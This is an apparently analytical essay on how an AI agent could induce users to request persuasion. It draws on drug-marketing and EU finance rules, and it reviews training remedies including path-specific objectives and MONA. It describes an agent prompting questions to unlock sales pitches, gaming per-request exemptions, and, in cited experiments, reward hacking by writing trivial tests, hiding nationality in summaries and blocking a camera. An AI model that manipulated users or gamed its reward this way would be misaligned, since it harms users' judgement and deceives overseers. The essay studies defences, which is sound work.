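Even when a question is genuine, FDA recommends limits on the company's answer. The company should answer only the specific question, narrowing it first if it is broad, but should also disclose relevant risks. If someone asks about using a drug in pregnant patients with diabetes, and the company knows that the drug causes fetal harm in pregnant patients with arthritis, the answer should mention that harm. It should also include evidence that casts doubt on the off-label use. Medical or scientific staff should write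 the answer without input from sales and marketing. The company should state prominently that FDA hasn't approved the use, and record who asked, what it told them and what they asked next.

FDA is stricter about questions in public forums. If somebody asks whether drug X can treat condition Y, the maker of drug X may reply, but only with contact details, so that off-label information reaches only people who asked for it. If the person asks which drug can treat condition Y, the maker should not reply, because the question doesn't name its product. An exemption based on the scope of the question would do the opposite, treating the second question as covering every drug, just as the shopper's request for a book covered the whole catalogue.

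These recommendations are not binding, and in February 2026 FDA still marked the guidance as a draft, "not for implementation". A company that departs from the guidance doesn't automatically break the law, although FDA could use the company's answer as evidence against it.

FDA also tolerates some information that nobody requested. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*, the agency issued final guidance in January 2025 on scientific information about unapproved uses that companies send to health care providers unprompted. If a company follows the recommendations, FDA doesn't intend to treat the communication alone as evidence of a new intended use. Mondaq's *FDA finalizes guidance on communication of unapproved uses* notes that the guidance was still awaiting approval from the Office of Management and Budget when it came out. A company can therefore receive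 lenient treatment without a request if it meets standards for what it says and speaks only to professionals. A separate permission for serious warnings from an AI would work similarly.

### How Parke-Davis got doctors to ask

In December 1993, the FDA approved Neurontin as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. Its maker, the Parke-Davis division of Warner-Lambert, also promoted it for pain, bipolar disorder and many other conditions. In 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to two offences and pay more than $430 million in fines and damages, according to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004).

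Parke-Davis had an internal rule much like the exemption. The company employed "medical liaisons", who were supposed to be neutral scientific experts. It held that liaisons, but not sales representatives, could discuss off-label uses with a doctor who raised the subject first.

Prosecutors described how staff got round this in the Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States*. One technique, called "probing", was to ask doctors general questions that would lead them to ask one in return. For example, a representative might ask whether a doctor knew that "over half the patients on Neurontin do not have epilepsy". Almost any reply would give the representative an opening to talk about the other uses. One liaison told colleagues in a broadcast message that a liaison could visit after a doctor asked a question, or "after the representative steers the doctor towards needing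 more information".

The Department of Justice also said that, at least once, the company planted people in the audience of a speaker who had proposed to make unfavourable remarks, and that these people asked questions that highlighted the drug's benefits.

These are the prosecution's claims, and no trial tested them. The guilty plea covered inadequate labelling and selling the drug for unapproved uses, not each sales tactic. Induced questions were only part of the campaign. Liaisons often raised off-label uses themselves, and Parke-Davis paid doctors to attend meetings about them at expensive resorts. Off-label use grew from about 15% of all Neurontin use in 1994 to 94% in 2002, but nobody can tell from this how much the probing contributed.

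To propose a fine, prosecutors had to estimate how many off-label prescriptions the campaign had caused. They looked at off-label sales before the campaign and at how much doctors had experimented with similar drugs, rather than sorting individual prescriptions into genuine and prompted ones. From this, the Department of Justice estimated that about 26% of Neurontin sales would have been off-label without improper promotion. The actual off-label share rose from 40% in mid-1995 to 84% in early 1999.

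A designer could make the same kind of estimate by comparing how often users ask the agent about brand X with how often they ask an assistant that has no stake in the brand. The difference would show how many extra questions the agent was producing. But an exemption has to be applied to one request at a time, and the comparison wouldn't identify which users would have asked anyway.

The investigation began because a former liaison, David Franklin, filed a whistleblower suit. Much of the evidence came from the company's voice mails and planning documents. A record of the doctors' questions alone would have shown professionals asking about a drug, which the rule permits.

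### Clients who approach a foreign firm first

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, lets a firm from outside the EU serve a client there without the usual authorisation if the client starts the service "at its own exclusive initiative". The wording comes from *Article 42 Provision of services at the exclusive initiative of the client*, from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator. MiCA, the EU's regulation on crypto-assets, contains almost the same exemption, set out in ESMA's *Article 61 Provision of crypto-asset services*. Lawyers call this "reverse solicitation". It lets people in the EU choose foreign firms, but it also frees those firms from needing authorisation, so they have a lot to gain from showing that the client approached them first.

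After the United Kingdom left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, British firms became foreign firms under EU rules. ESMA (2021) warned that some firms were using general clauses in their terms of business, or pop-up "I agree" boxes, to have clients state that they were making any transaction on their own exclusive initiative. The preamble to MiFID II, quoted in Mondaq's *ESMA issues statement on reverse solicitation rules under MiFID II*, already denied the exemption to firms that had solicited the client, regardless of any clause or disclaimer. MiCA puts the same rule in an article rather than in its preamble.

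A clause stating that the client made the first approach doesn't settle the matter, because signing it can't change who actually did. The firm writes the clause, and a client who wants the service will tick the box whether or not an advertisement brought them there. An AI assistant could similarly ask, "Please confirm that you requested this recommendation." Most users would click just to continue, so the click would be even weaker evidence of a genuine request than the "yes" to the original offer.

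ESMA's *Final Report on the guidelines on reverse solicitation* (2024) goes into more detail for crypto-assets. ESMA issued the guidelines on February 26, 2025, according to MLGTS's *ESMA issues Guidelines on reverse solicitation under MiCA regulation* (2025), and set them to apply 60 days after publication in all the EU's official languages. National regulators must make every effort to follow them or tell ESMA why they don't.

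The guidelines interpret solicitation broadly and the client's initiative narrowly. Solicitation can include banner advertisements, sponsorship deals, invitations to training courses and general advertising for a brand. It also includes promotion by influencers who act for the firm, even without a contract or payment. Purely educational material doesn't count, but it becomes solicitation if, for example, it directs readers to the firm's website. An independent review doesn't count either, as long as the firm didn't know about it, encourage it or help with it.

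Many of the people ESMA consulted complained that this would leave almost no room for genuine requests. ESMA replied that the law covers promotion by any means of communication. It added that, for marketing to count as solicitation, the firm should intend to reach EU clients, or at least know that the marketing is very likely to reach a significant number of them. Running a Spanish-language website from a Spanish-speaking country outside Europe doesn't by itself count as solicitation, but optimising the site to attract people searching from Spain points towards it.

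A genuine request also lasts only a limited time. If a client contacts a firm to buy crypto-asset X, the firm can tell the client about other assets of the same type during that transaction, but it can't return a month later to market those assets or X itself. ESMA leaves the exact limit to the facts of each case and defines "same type" narrowly, so an asset that is easy to sell is a different type from one that isn't. The firm can continue an ongoing service the client requested, but can't use the relationship to sell new things. The assistant that asked every new user "Shall I let you know when I spot a better option?" would fail this test both for prompting the permission and for continuing to use it.

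Two respondents to ESMA's consultation suggested capping the number and volume of transactions that a firm could justify by reverse solicitation. ESMA answered that a large number might indicate a breach, but that staying under a cap wouldn't show that any of the transactions was genuine. An influence allowance for AI agents has the same problem, because an agent that stays within it may still have prompted every question.

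ESMA expects firms to be able to produce records of who took the initiative. It also lists ways for regulators to look for solicitation themselves. They can survey consumers about which firms they use, monitor social media marketing, exchange information with the police and tax authorities, and follow up on complaints and whistleblower tips.

### Rules written for AI

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if nobody intended it. None of these conditions depends on who raised the subject, and the article contains no exemption for influence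 that a user requested.

The Act's preamble says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment, carried out to medical standards and with, for example, the patient's "explicit consent". The preamble also protects "common and legitimate commercial practices" such as lawful advertising.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited AI practices, from February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. In the Commission's view, persuaders are open about their aims, give people accurate information and leave them able to weigh it, while manipulators usually work covertly and often benefit at the other person's expense. Consent can help to show that someone knew about the influence and chose it freely, but it is one consideration among several, and agreeing to a conversation doesn't make a deceptive technique acceptable.

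The ban would probably not cover the offer about brand X. A remark that makes someone curious about a painkiller would hardly count as a manipulative technique under the Act, and buying the second-best painkiller is not usually a significant harm. An influence penalty is meant to apply to milder influence than the Act prohibits.

OpenAI has also published rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. The December 18, 2025 version says the assistant should never try to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering can include leaving out relevant facts or emphasising some viewpoints over others. The assistant should volunteer relevant information and should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. A user can ask it to argue for one side.

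In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks the model to share relevant information by default. On divisive political subjects, Claude should generally not volunteer its own opinions but should be willing to make the best case for a view it doesn't hold. Arguing a side or writing persuasively at a user's request doesn't count as lying. Even then, Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or "bypass someone's rational agency". Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does for users but can't turn it against those users' interests.

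Both companies therefore treat a request as permission for one-sided content but not for manipulation. Neither document treats an answer differently when the assistant prompted the question. The closest either comes is a warning sign in Anthropic's constitution that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. An assistant could apply that to an offer by asking whether the user would still accept it if the motive were disclosed, as in "Would you like to know which alternative I suggest? Its manufacturer pays for my recommendations." These documents state the companies' aims and aren't evidence of how the models behave.

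### Four tests the rules share

The medicines and finance rules rely on much the same four tests, and parts of them reappear in the rules for AI.

| Test | US medicines | EU finance | Conversation with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the topic? | Any prompting by the company makes the question solicited | Any promotion aimed at EU clients defeats the exemption | Too strict for most subjects |
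| What does the answer cover? | The specific question and relevant risks | The same type of product, during the original transaction | Carries over well |
| Who gains? | The company sells the drug, so its sales staff stay out of the answer | The firm wants the client, and so may people who promote it | Carries over if someone can find out what the agent gains |
| What record exists? | The request, the answer and any follow-up | The history of the firm's contact with the client | Easy to keep, but shows little about motive |

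The test of who raised the topic changes most when applied to AI. A drug company is only occasionally in touch with a doctor, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company prompted a particular question. But an AI assistant writes half of every conversation, and nearly every question after the first responds to something it wrote.

Suppose an assistant asks whether the user is taking any medicine before it recommends a wine. The user names one and asks whether it matters. Under "prompted in any way", this question is solicited and the answer loses its exemption. If the user starts at 0.3 and the penalty weight is 6, the honest answer scores about −4.8, and the assistant scores higher by never asking about medicines. A drug company can usually avoid prompting questions about off-label uses without doing harm, but an assistant that avoided all clarifying questions would be worse at its job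 and sometimes dangerous.

The strict test would also exclude people who really want to know. In the earlier example, 40% of the users who accepted the agent's offer had wanted advice about alternatives beforehand. FDA can accept this because a doctor with a serious interest can still write to the company's medical department. A chatbot user could ask again in their own words, but a question that repeats the agent's suggestion is hardly more independent than a "yes". It seems better to apply the strict test only to subjects on which the agent gains from a particular conclusion, and to let the agent prompt questions on the rest.

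Regulators similarly limit their tests to sellers and those acting for them. FDA's rules about off-label questions apply to a drug's manufacturer or distributor, not to an independent doctor who recommends the same use. ESMA lets a reviewer praise a crypto firm as long as the reviewer isn't acting for it. In both cases the regulator knows who has something to sell. This is harder to know with an AI, because its owner may have undisclosed sponsors, and training may have rewarded it for a conclusion that nobody chose. FDA's remedy of keeping sales staff away from the answers also has no simple equivalent for AI. A company can give the question to a different department, but telling a model to answer as a neutral scientist doesn't remove what it learned from being rewarded for sales.

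The limits on what an answer covers need the least change. FDA's advice to narrow broad questions would stop an agent from treating "Can you help with my headaches?" as a request for a product. Its exception for relevant risks matches the context a user needs to avoid a false conclusion. ESMA's time limit can apply to conversations. If a user asks about painkillers, the agent can compare several in its reply, but that question shouldn't exempt a recommendation the agent volunteers much later.

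Chatbot conversations are easier to check than sales visits because they are already text. Nobody transcribed most of what Parke-Davis's representatives told doctors. With a chatbot, a designer can look back at what came before the user's question instead of treating the latest message as proof that the request was genuine. Keeping these records for months puts users' privacy at risk, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and relationships. But without them, the designer would miss cases where an assistant had repeatedly mentioned additives in the months before the user asked about them.

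The evidence that convicted Parke-Davis included recorded messages in which employees, who knew what probing was for, described it to one another. Even a complete transcript wouldn't contain that kind of evidence. An agent that has learned to end its answers with a remark about alternatives may have no plan for anyone to discover. Investigators would need to examine what its training rewarded, and whether it makes such remarks more often when a sale depends on them.

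## How could a designer remove the gain from induced requests?

If an agent gained nothing from users' opinions of brand X, it would have no reason to get them to ask about the brand. A designer who can't remove that gain can still try to stop the agent from increasing it by prompting questions.

### The counterfactual discount

The most direct remedy waives the penalty only in proportion to how likely the request was without the agent's prompting. Let *p* be the share of users who would have asked unprompted, and *q* the share who ask after the agent's prompt. The score for an answer is then

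task reward − β × (1 − *p*/*q*) × requested belief change

and belief changes outside the question incur the full penalty as before. If the agent hasn't prompted the question, *p* equals *q* and the answer is fully exempt.

Suppose 5% of users would have asked about alternatives to the medicine on their own, and 50% ask after the agent offers to suggest one. At a weight of 2, the full penalty for the brand X pitch is 0.76. The discount waives a tenth of it, leaving about 0.69, which is more than the 0.5 the agent gains from the pitch. Across 100 users, the total penalty is the same as if the agent received the full penalty for the 45 extra requests and none for the 5 that would have come anyway. The agent now averages 0.91 instead of 1.25 when it answers, makes the offer and pitches to those who accept, so it scores higher without the offer.

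A useful offer incurs the same kind of penalty. The table compares three offers that the agent could make after its honest answer about alcohol. In the second, the agent's reply raises the user's confidence from 0.3 to 0.8 that waiting a day before drinking is enough. In the third, it raises their confidence from 0.1 to 0.95 that grapefruit interferes with the medicine. Both replies are honest and earn a reward of 1.

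| Offer | Would ask unprompted | Ask after the offer | Share of penalty waived | Remaining penalty | Score for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which alternative the agent suggests | 5% | 50% | 10% | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| How long to wait before drinking | 40% | 60% | 67% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Which foods to avoid | 2% | 60% | 3% | 3.86 | −2.86 |

The offer about foods does worst because few people know to ask and the answer is very informative. So the discount most disadvantages offers that teach people something they didn't know they needed to know.

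Some users value those offers. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system that helps people discuss proposed rules for AI and suggests follow-up questions. One participant chose a suggested question about what happens to users' data after a bill's 60-day retention period, and called it "a good point". Another liked being shown issues they "maybe didn't think" to ask about. A third said they would want to choose their questions more deliberately if they had a real say in the decision. A designer could respect both wishes by applying the discount only where the agent has a stake, as with the strict test of who raised the topic. The discount would not apply to the offer about foods.

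The designer also has to estimate the 5% unprompted request rate, because nobody can observe the same user both with and without the offer. One method is to withhold the offer from a random group of users and count how many ask anyway. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. At a weight of 2, the AI gains from the pitch only if the designer estimates the unprompted rate at above 17%, and at a weight of 6, only above 39%. But the higher weight also triples the penalty on useful offers.

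A bigger difficulty is that the agent can raise the unprompted rate. If it has been mentioning additives for months, many users will ask about them without an offer, and those questions will count as genuine under the discount. The comparison group would have to be people who had always used an assistant with no stake in brand X.

*The Power of Framing* (2025) attempted a similar estimate for web searches. It compared the wording of people's follow-up queries with that of their previous query and the headline they selected in between, and attributed about 35% of the new query's direction to the headline. Follow-up queries were closer in meaning to the headlines than in a shuffled control, but only by 0.036 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This method measures what shaped a question's wording, not whether the person would have asked one, so it could only roughly substitute for the unprompted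 rate.

Nobody seems to have trained a language model with a discount of this kind.

### Unriggable learning

A similar problem can arise in agents that learn their goals from people. If such an agent can influence what people tell it, it can steer them towards giving it a goal that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that limit this.

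In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, which makes the learning process riggable.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the goal it ends up with on average. This would be true if each parent were equally likely to give either answer. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. This would be true if the parents always agreed, because asking either one would reveal the same fact.

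These conditions apply to requests if we treat the exemption as what the agent learns. The agent learns from a user's question that influence about brand X is exempt. Under a plain exemption, 5% of users ask if the agent stays quiet and 50% ask if it makes the offer, so the agent can rig the process by making the offer. Under the discount, 50% still ask after the offer, but each of those requests waives only a tenth of the penalty. The average exemption is then 5% whether or not the agent makes the offer, which makes the process unriggable.

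That still leaves room for manipulation, as another example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

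An agent could exploit the discount in a similar way by discouraging sceptical users who would have asked about brand X and prompting an equal number of trusting users to ask. The overall request rate would stay at 5%, so the discount would waive the whole penalty, and the agent would be pitching to the people who were easiest to persuade.

An uninfluenceable exemption would remove the gain from induced requests because it would depend on what each user would have asked for if the agent had never prompted them. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. But it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

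They tested this in a small simulated grid where a robot could fetch money or a stethoscope, and each step lowered its score by 0.1. In one test, the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor". The ordinary learner had this information but still walked to the mother, because only her answer would make fetching money, the easier goal, count. It scored 9.5. The counterfactual learner, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said, went straight to the money and scored 9.9. In another test, both parents would have said "doctor", and the ordinary learner avoided both of them and took the money.

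Both habits have counterparts in conversation. An agent might ask "Would you like to know which alternative I suggest?" only to get a yes, and avoid asking anything that could lead the user to withdraw permission. Armstrong and colleagues also mention a case very close to an induced request, in which an algorithm earns its reward when a user enters the correct password and therefore has reason to reveal the password while asking for it.

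An uninfluenceable exemption has a serious drawback, because it ignores wishes that develop during a conversation. If a student asks about compatibilism only because a tutor mentioned it, the tutor's answer would lose its exemption, as would the answers to most good follow-up questions. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designer would therefore have to decide in advance what counts as asking, and users could do little to change that later.

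The closest experiment on language models concerns influence in the opposite direction, from user to model. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tries to stop models from giving in to pressure from users while keeping them responsive to evidence. The method adjusts a model's internal activity to match what the model would report without the pressure. On one benchmark, the adjusted model resisted pressure and accepted genuine evidence essentially every time. Yang and Yeung call this an upper bound, because they could construct the pressure-free version of each situation. Constructing a version of a user whom the agent had never prompted would be much harder.

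### Path-specific objectives

The discount penalizes the agent for influence that follows an induced request. A designer could instead stop giving the agent credit for inducing the request. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. It applies to what they call "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate.

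In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late and earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path.

The path-specific method treats the person's position as delicate. It scores the agent's options as if the person stayed wherever they would have been without the agent's interference. Under this scoring, the person still blocks the short path after a push, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

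For requests, the delicate part is what the user wants to know. The method scores the offer about alternatives as if 5% of users would then ask, the same share as without the offer. The offer then adds nothing to the agent's score, and if it irritates users even slightly, the agent scores higher by leaving it out. Once a user has asked, the agent answers under the ordinary exemption. An offer to explain which foods to avoid doesn't incur the large penalty it would under the discount, but it earns no credit for the later answer. The agent would make that offer only if something else rewarded it, such as users' approval of the offer.

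This removes the reason to induce requests, but the agent can still induce them by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrated the general problem in a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. Similarly, an assistant that mentions alternatives just to be thorough would prompt questions about them, and could then pitch brand X to everyone who asked.

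The method is therefore safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others push them toward many different views. Curiosity is probably less stable, since a passing remark can make someone ask a question.

The designer also needs to know what the user would have asked. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the quantities the method needs. The designer would have to compute them in a simulation of users or make further assumptions.

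Apparently no one has published a test of whether path-specific training stops a language model from prompting users to ask questions. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) uses related mathematics to separate direct from indirect effects when training language models, but those effects are between parts of the model's own reasoning and don't involve users.

### Short planning horizons

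The designer could also score each reply on its own, so that an offer gets no credit for the question it prompts. An advantage is that nobody has to estimate what users would have asked without the offer.

Carroll and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper why the horizon, meaning how far ahead training counts rewards, affects influence in more than one way. A shorter horizon puts some influence out of reach, because an agent can't learn a ten-step plan if training counts rewards only three steps ahead. It can also make influence not worth the effort, as in their example where turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist became worthwhile only from the third step.

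They also prove a result for a simplified case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without the change, every best policy will influence the person when the horizon is long enough.

But a short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more immediate reward but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A recommender that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. The researchers note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

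Teasers in a chatbot could work the same way. Suppose a reply that ends "You'll never believe what else it interacts with" earns an extra 0.1 in reward from users who find it intriguing, but later loses 0.3 because they trust the assistant less. If training scores only the current reply, the agent learns to write teasers. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive to set up a later pitch, but also an incentive to avoid annoying users.

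Training on immediate approval may also reward replies that undermine users' judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and supplies the reward in much language-model training. The model showed no strong preference for replies that could undermine users' judgement, but it sometimes chose them when alternatives that would not were available. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may favour such replies in the short term. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, similarly warns that training on immediate approval rewards agreement and validation.

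Longer training conversations don't solve this by themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The model exploited the same reward flaws as when training scored one reply at a time.

Designers can also think a system has a short horizon when it doesn't. Carroll and colleagues note that this is often hard to tell. If a company scores replies one at a time but keeps whichever version of the assistant sells most over a month, it can favour a version that prompts profitable questions.

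Short horizons seem most useful against slow shaping. Training that looks only at the current reply doesn't reward an assistant for mentioning additives for months before anyone asks about them. The discount and path-specific training are weakest here because it is hard to know what the user would otherwise have been curious about.

For influence that builds up anyway, Kanwal and Tran propose a cap on each step and another on the total, both measured against how the person would have changed under a baseline policy. One measure they suggest is Wasserstein distance, which can equal the change in probability for a yes-or-no belief. Ten steps of 0.04 then add up to 0.4, the same as a single pitch that raises confidence in brand X from 0.2 to 0.6. With KL divergence, splitting up the pitch cut the total by more than nine tenths. However, Kanwal and Tran designed their caps for preferences, and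 a cap on beliefs would also limit a philosophy course the user had asked for.

### MONA

A very short-sighted agent might never learn to make a useful offer, because the benefit comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, combine a short horizon with an overseer who looks ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training scores each action by

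immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval reflects how useful the action looks for the future. The overseer has to judge this without seeing what the action leads to. An overseer could therefore approve an offer to explain which foods to avoid, which neither the discount nor path-specific training would reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. If the overseer also approves the offer about brand X, the agent will still make it, but the later sale gives the agent no reason to prefer that offer to another the overseer likes equally well.

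They tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks. In one, the model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Writing the tests resembles inducing a request because the tests determine what the program must do to earn reward.

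In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, by describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances. With MONA training, nationality did not affect the decisions.

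The third test used a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results, the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA. A perfect overseer gave the approval in that test. When Heath replaced it with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best version never cheated but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent may not have trained for long enough.

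The overseer must not base approval on results. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and scored the summary by how that decision turned out. The agent again learned to hide a signal of nationality in the summary's tone, this time for the frozen model. A designer who scored the offer about brand X by simulating the rest of the conversation, including the sale, would likewise bring back the incentive.

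That restriction may make it harder to train an assistant to ask good questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to find out what users need before answering. It credits each question for later progress as well as for the information it produces immediately, because scoring only the current step leaves out what the question leads to. This seems safe if the assistant is rewarded only for understanding the user, but if the reward includes sales, the same method would teach the assistant which questions lead to sales.

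MONA also doesn't help with anything the agent can do in a single reply. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. If a user asks about alternatives for any reason, the agent still earns 0.5 immediately for the pitch. A designer would need another rule for the pitch, such as separate allowances for each belief or the counterfactual discount.

The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it could prevent them from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. That risk seems smaller for offers and suggested questions, which an overseer can usually judge by reading them. But none of the three experiments involved a conversation with a user, so they don't show how well MONA would prevent induced requests.

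### Letting another component choose the suggestions

A designer could also use one model to write the answers and another to choose the follow-up questions, so that the agent that gains from the suggestions no longer makes them. The second model would have no stake in brand X, so it could suggest a balanced set of questions about the brand.

The loan experiment suggests how this could fail. The frozen model there had no reward of its own, but the agent learned to write summaries that made the model decide as the agent needed. If the answering agent is still rewarded for questions about brand X, it could learn to write answers that lead the second model to suggest them. The designer could prevent this by showing the second model only the user's question, but its suggestions would then often be irrelevant or repeat the answer. The designer would probably do better to let the second model read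 the answer but to give the answering agent no credit for anything that follows a suggestion.

If the company trains the second model to keep people talking, that training will encourage it to write teasers. Separation is also hard to apply to clarifying questions, because the answering agent can identify what information it is missing. An outside model could check those questions for bias, but this would make replies slower and more expensive.

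Nobody seems to have tested whether separating the two jobs reduces induced requests in a language model.

### Recording who raised a topic

A designer could also record whether the user or the agent introduced each topic. The system could then apply the discount to topics the agent raised and fully exempt those the user raised.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes "induced intents", in which people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. It recommends that systems record where each intention came from and, if the user and the system both contributed, how much each did. It would be unwise to rely on users to remember this, because research cited in *Who Asked for This?* (2026) found that people's memory of whether an idea was theirs or the AI's declines most sharply when they have mixed their own work with the AI's.

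*Souffleur* (2026) built a display of this kind for spoken conversations with an AI. It shows the person's words in one colour and the agent's in another, and marks whether each topic came mostly from the person, mostly from the agent or from both. The designers had seen how easily the system's share could grow. In one participant's workspace, automatic processes had made 68 of the 75 changes, the agent had made 7 and the participant had made none. A user who saw that most of the talk about brand X came from the agent might be more careful, although "Sponsored" labels did little to protect book shoppers.

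Software can also trace how topics develop. *Tokengeist* (2026) works backwards through a conversation to find which earlier messages a later one depended on, and builds a graph of the connections. It scored roughly twice as well as methods that look for all the sources in a single pass. But a language model produced the reference answers, so the score measures agreement with that model's judgement, not with what caused each message. The method also traces whole messages, so it can't separate an honest answer from a remark about brand X at the end of it.

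Even a perfect record would show only who mentioned a topic first. A user may have been about to ask about alternatives when the agent offered to suggest one, or may ask about additives because of an advertisement they saw. An agent could also induce a request without the record showing it, by saying that some painkillers work faster than others and letting the user ask which.
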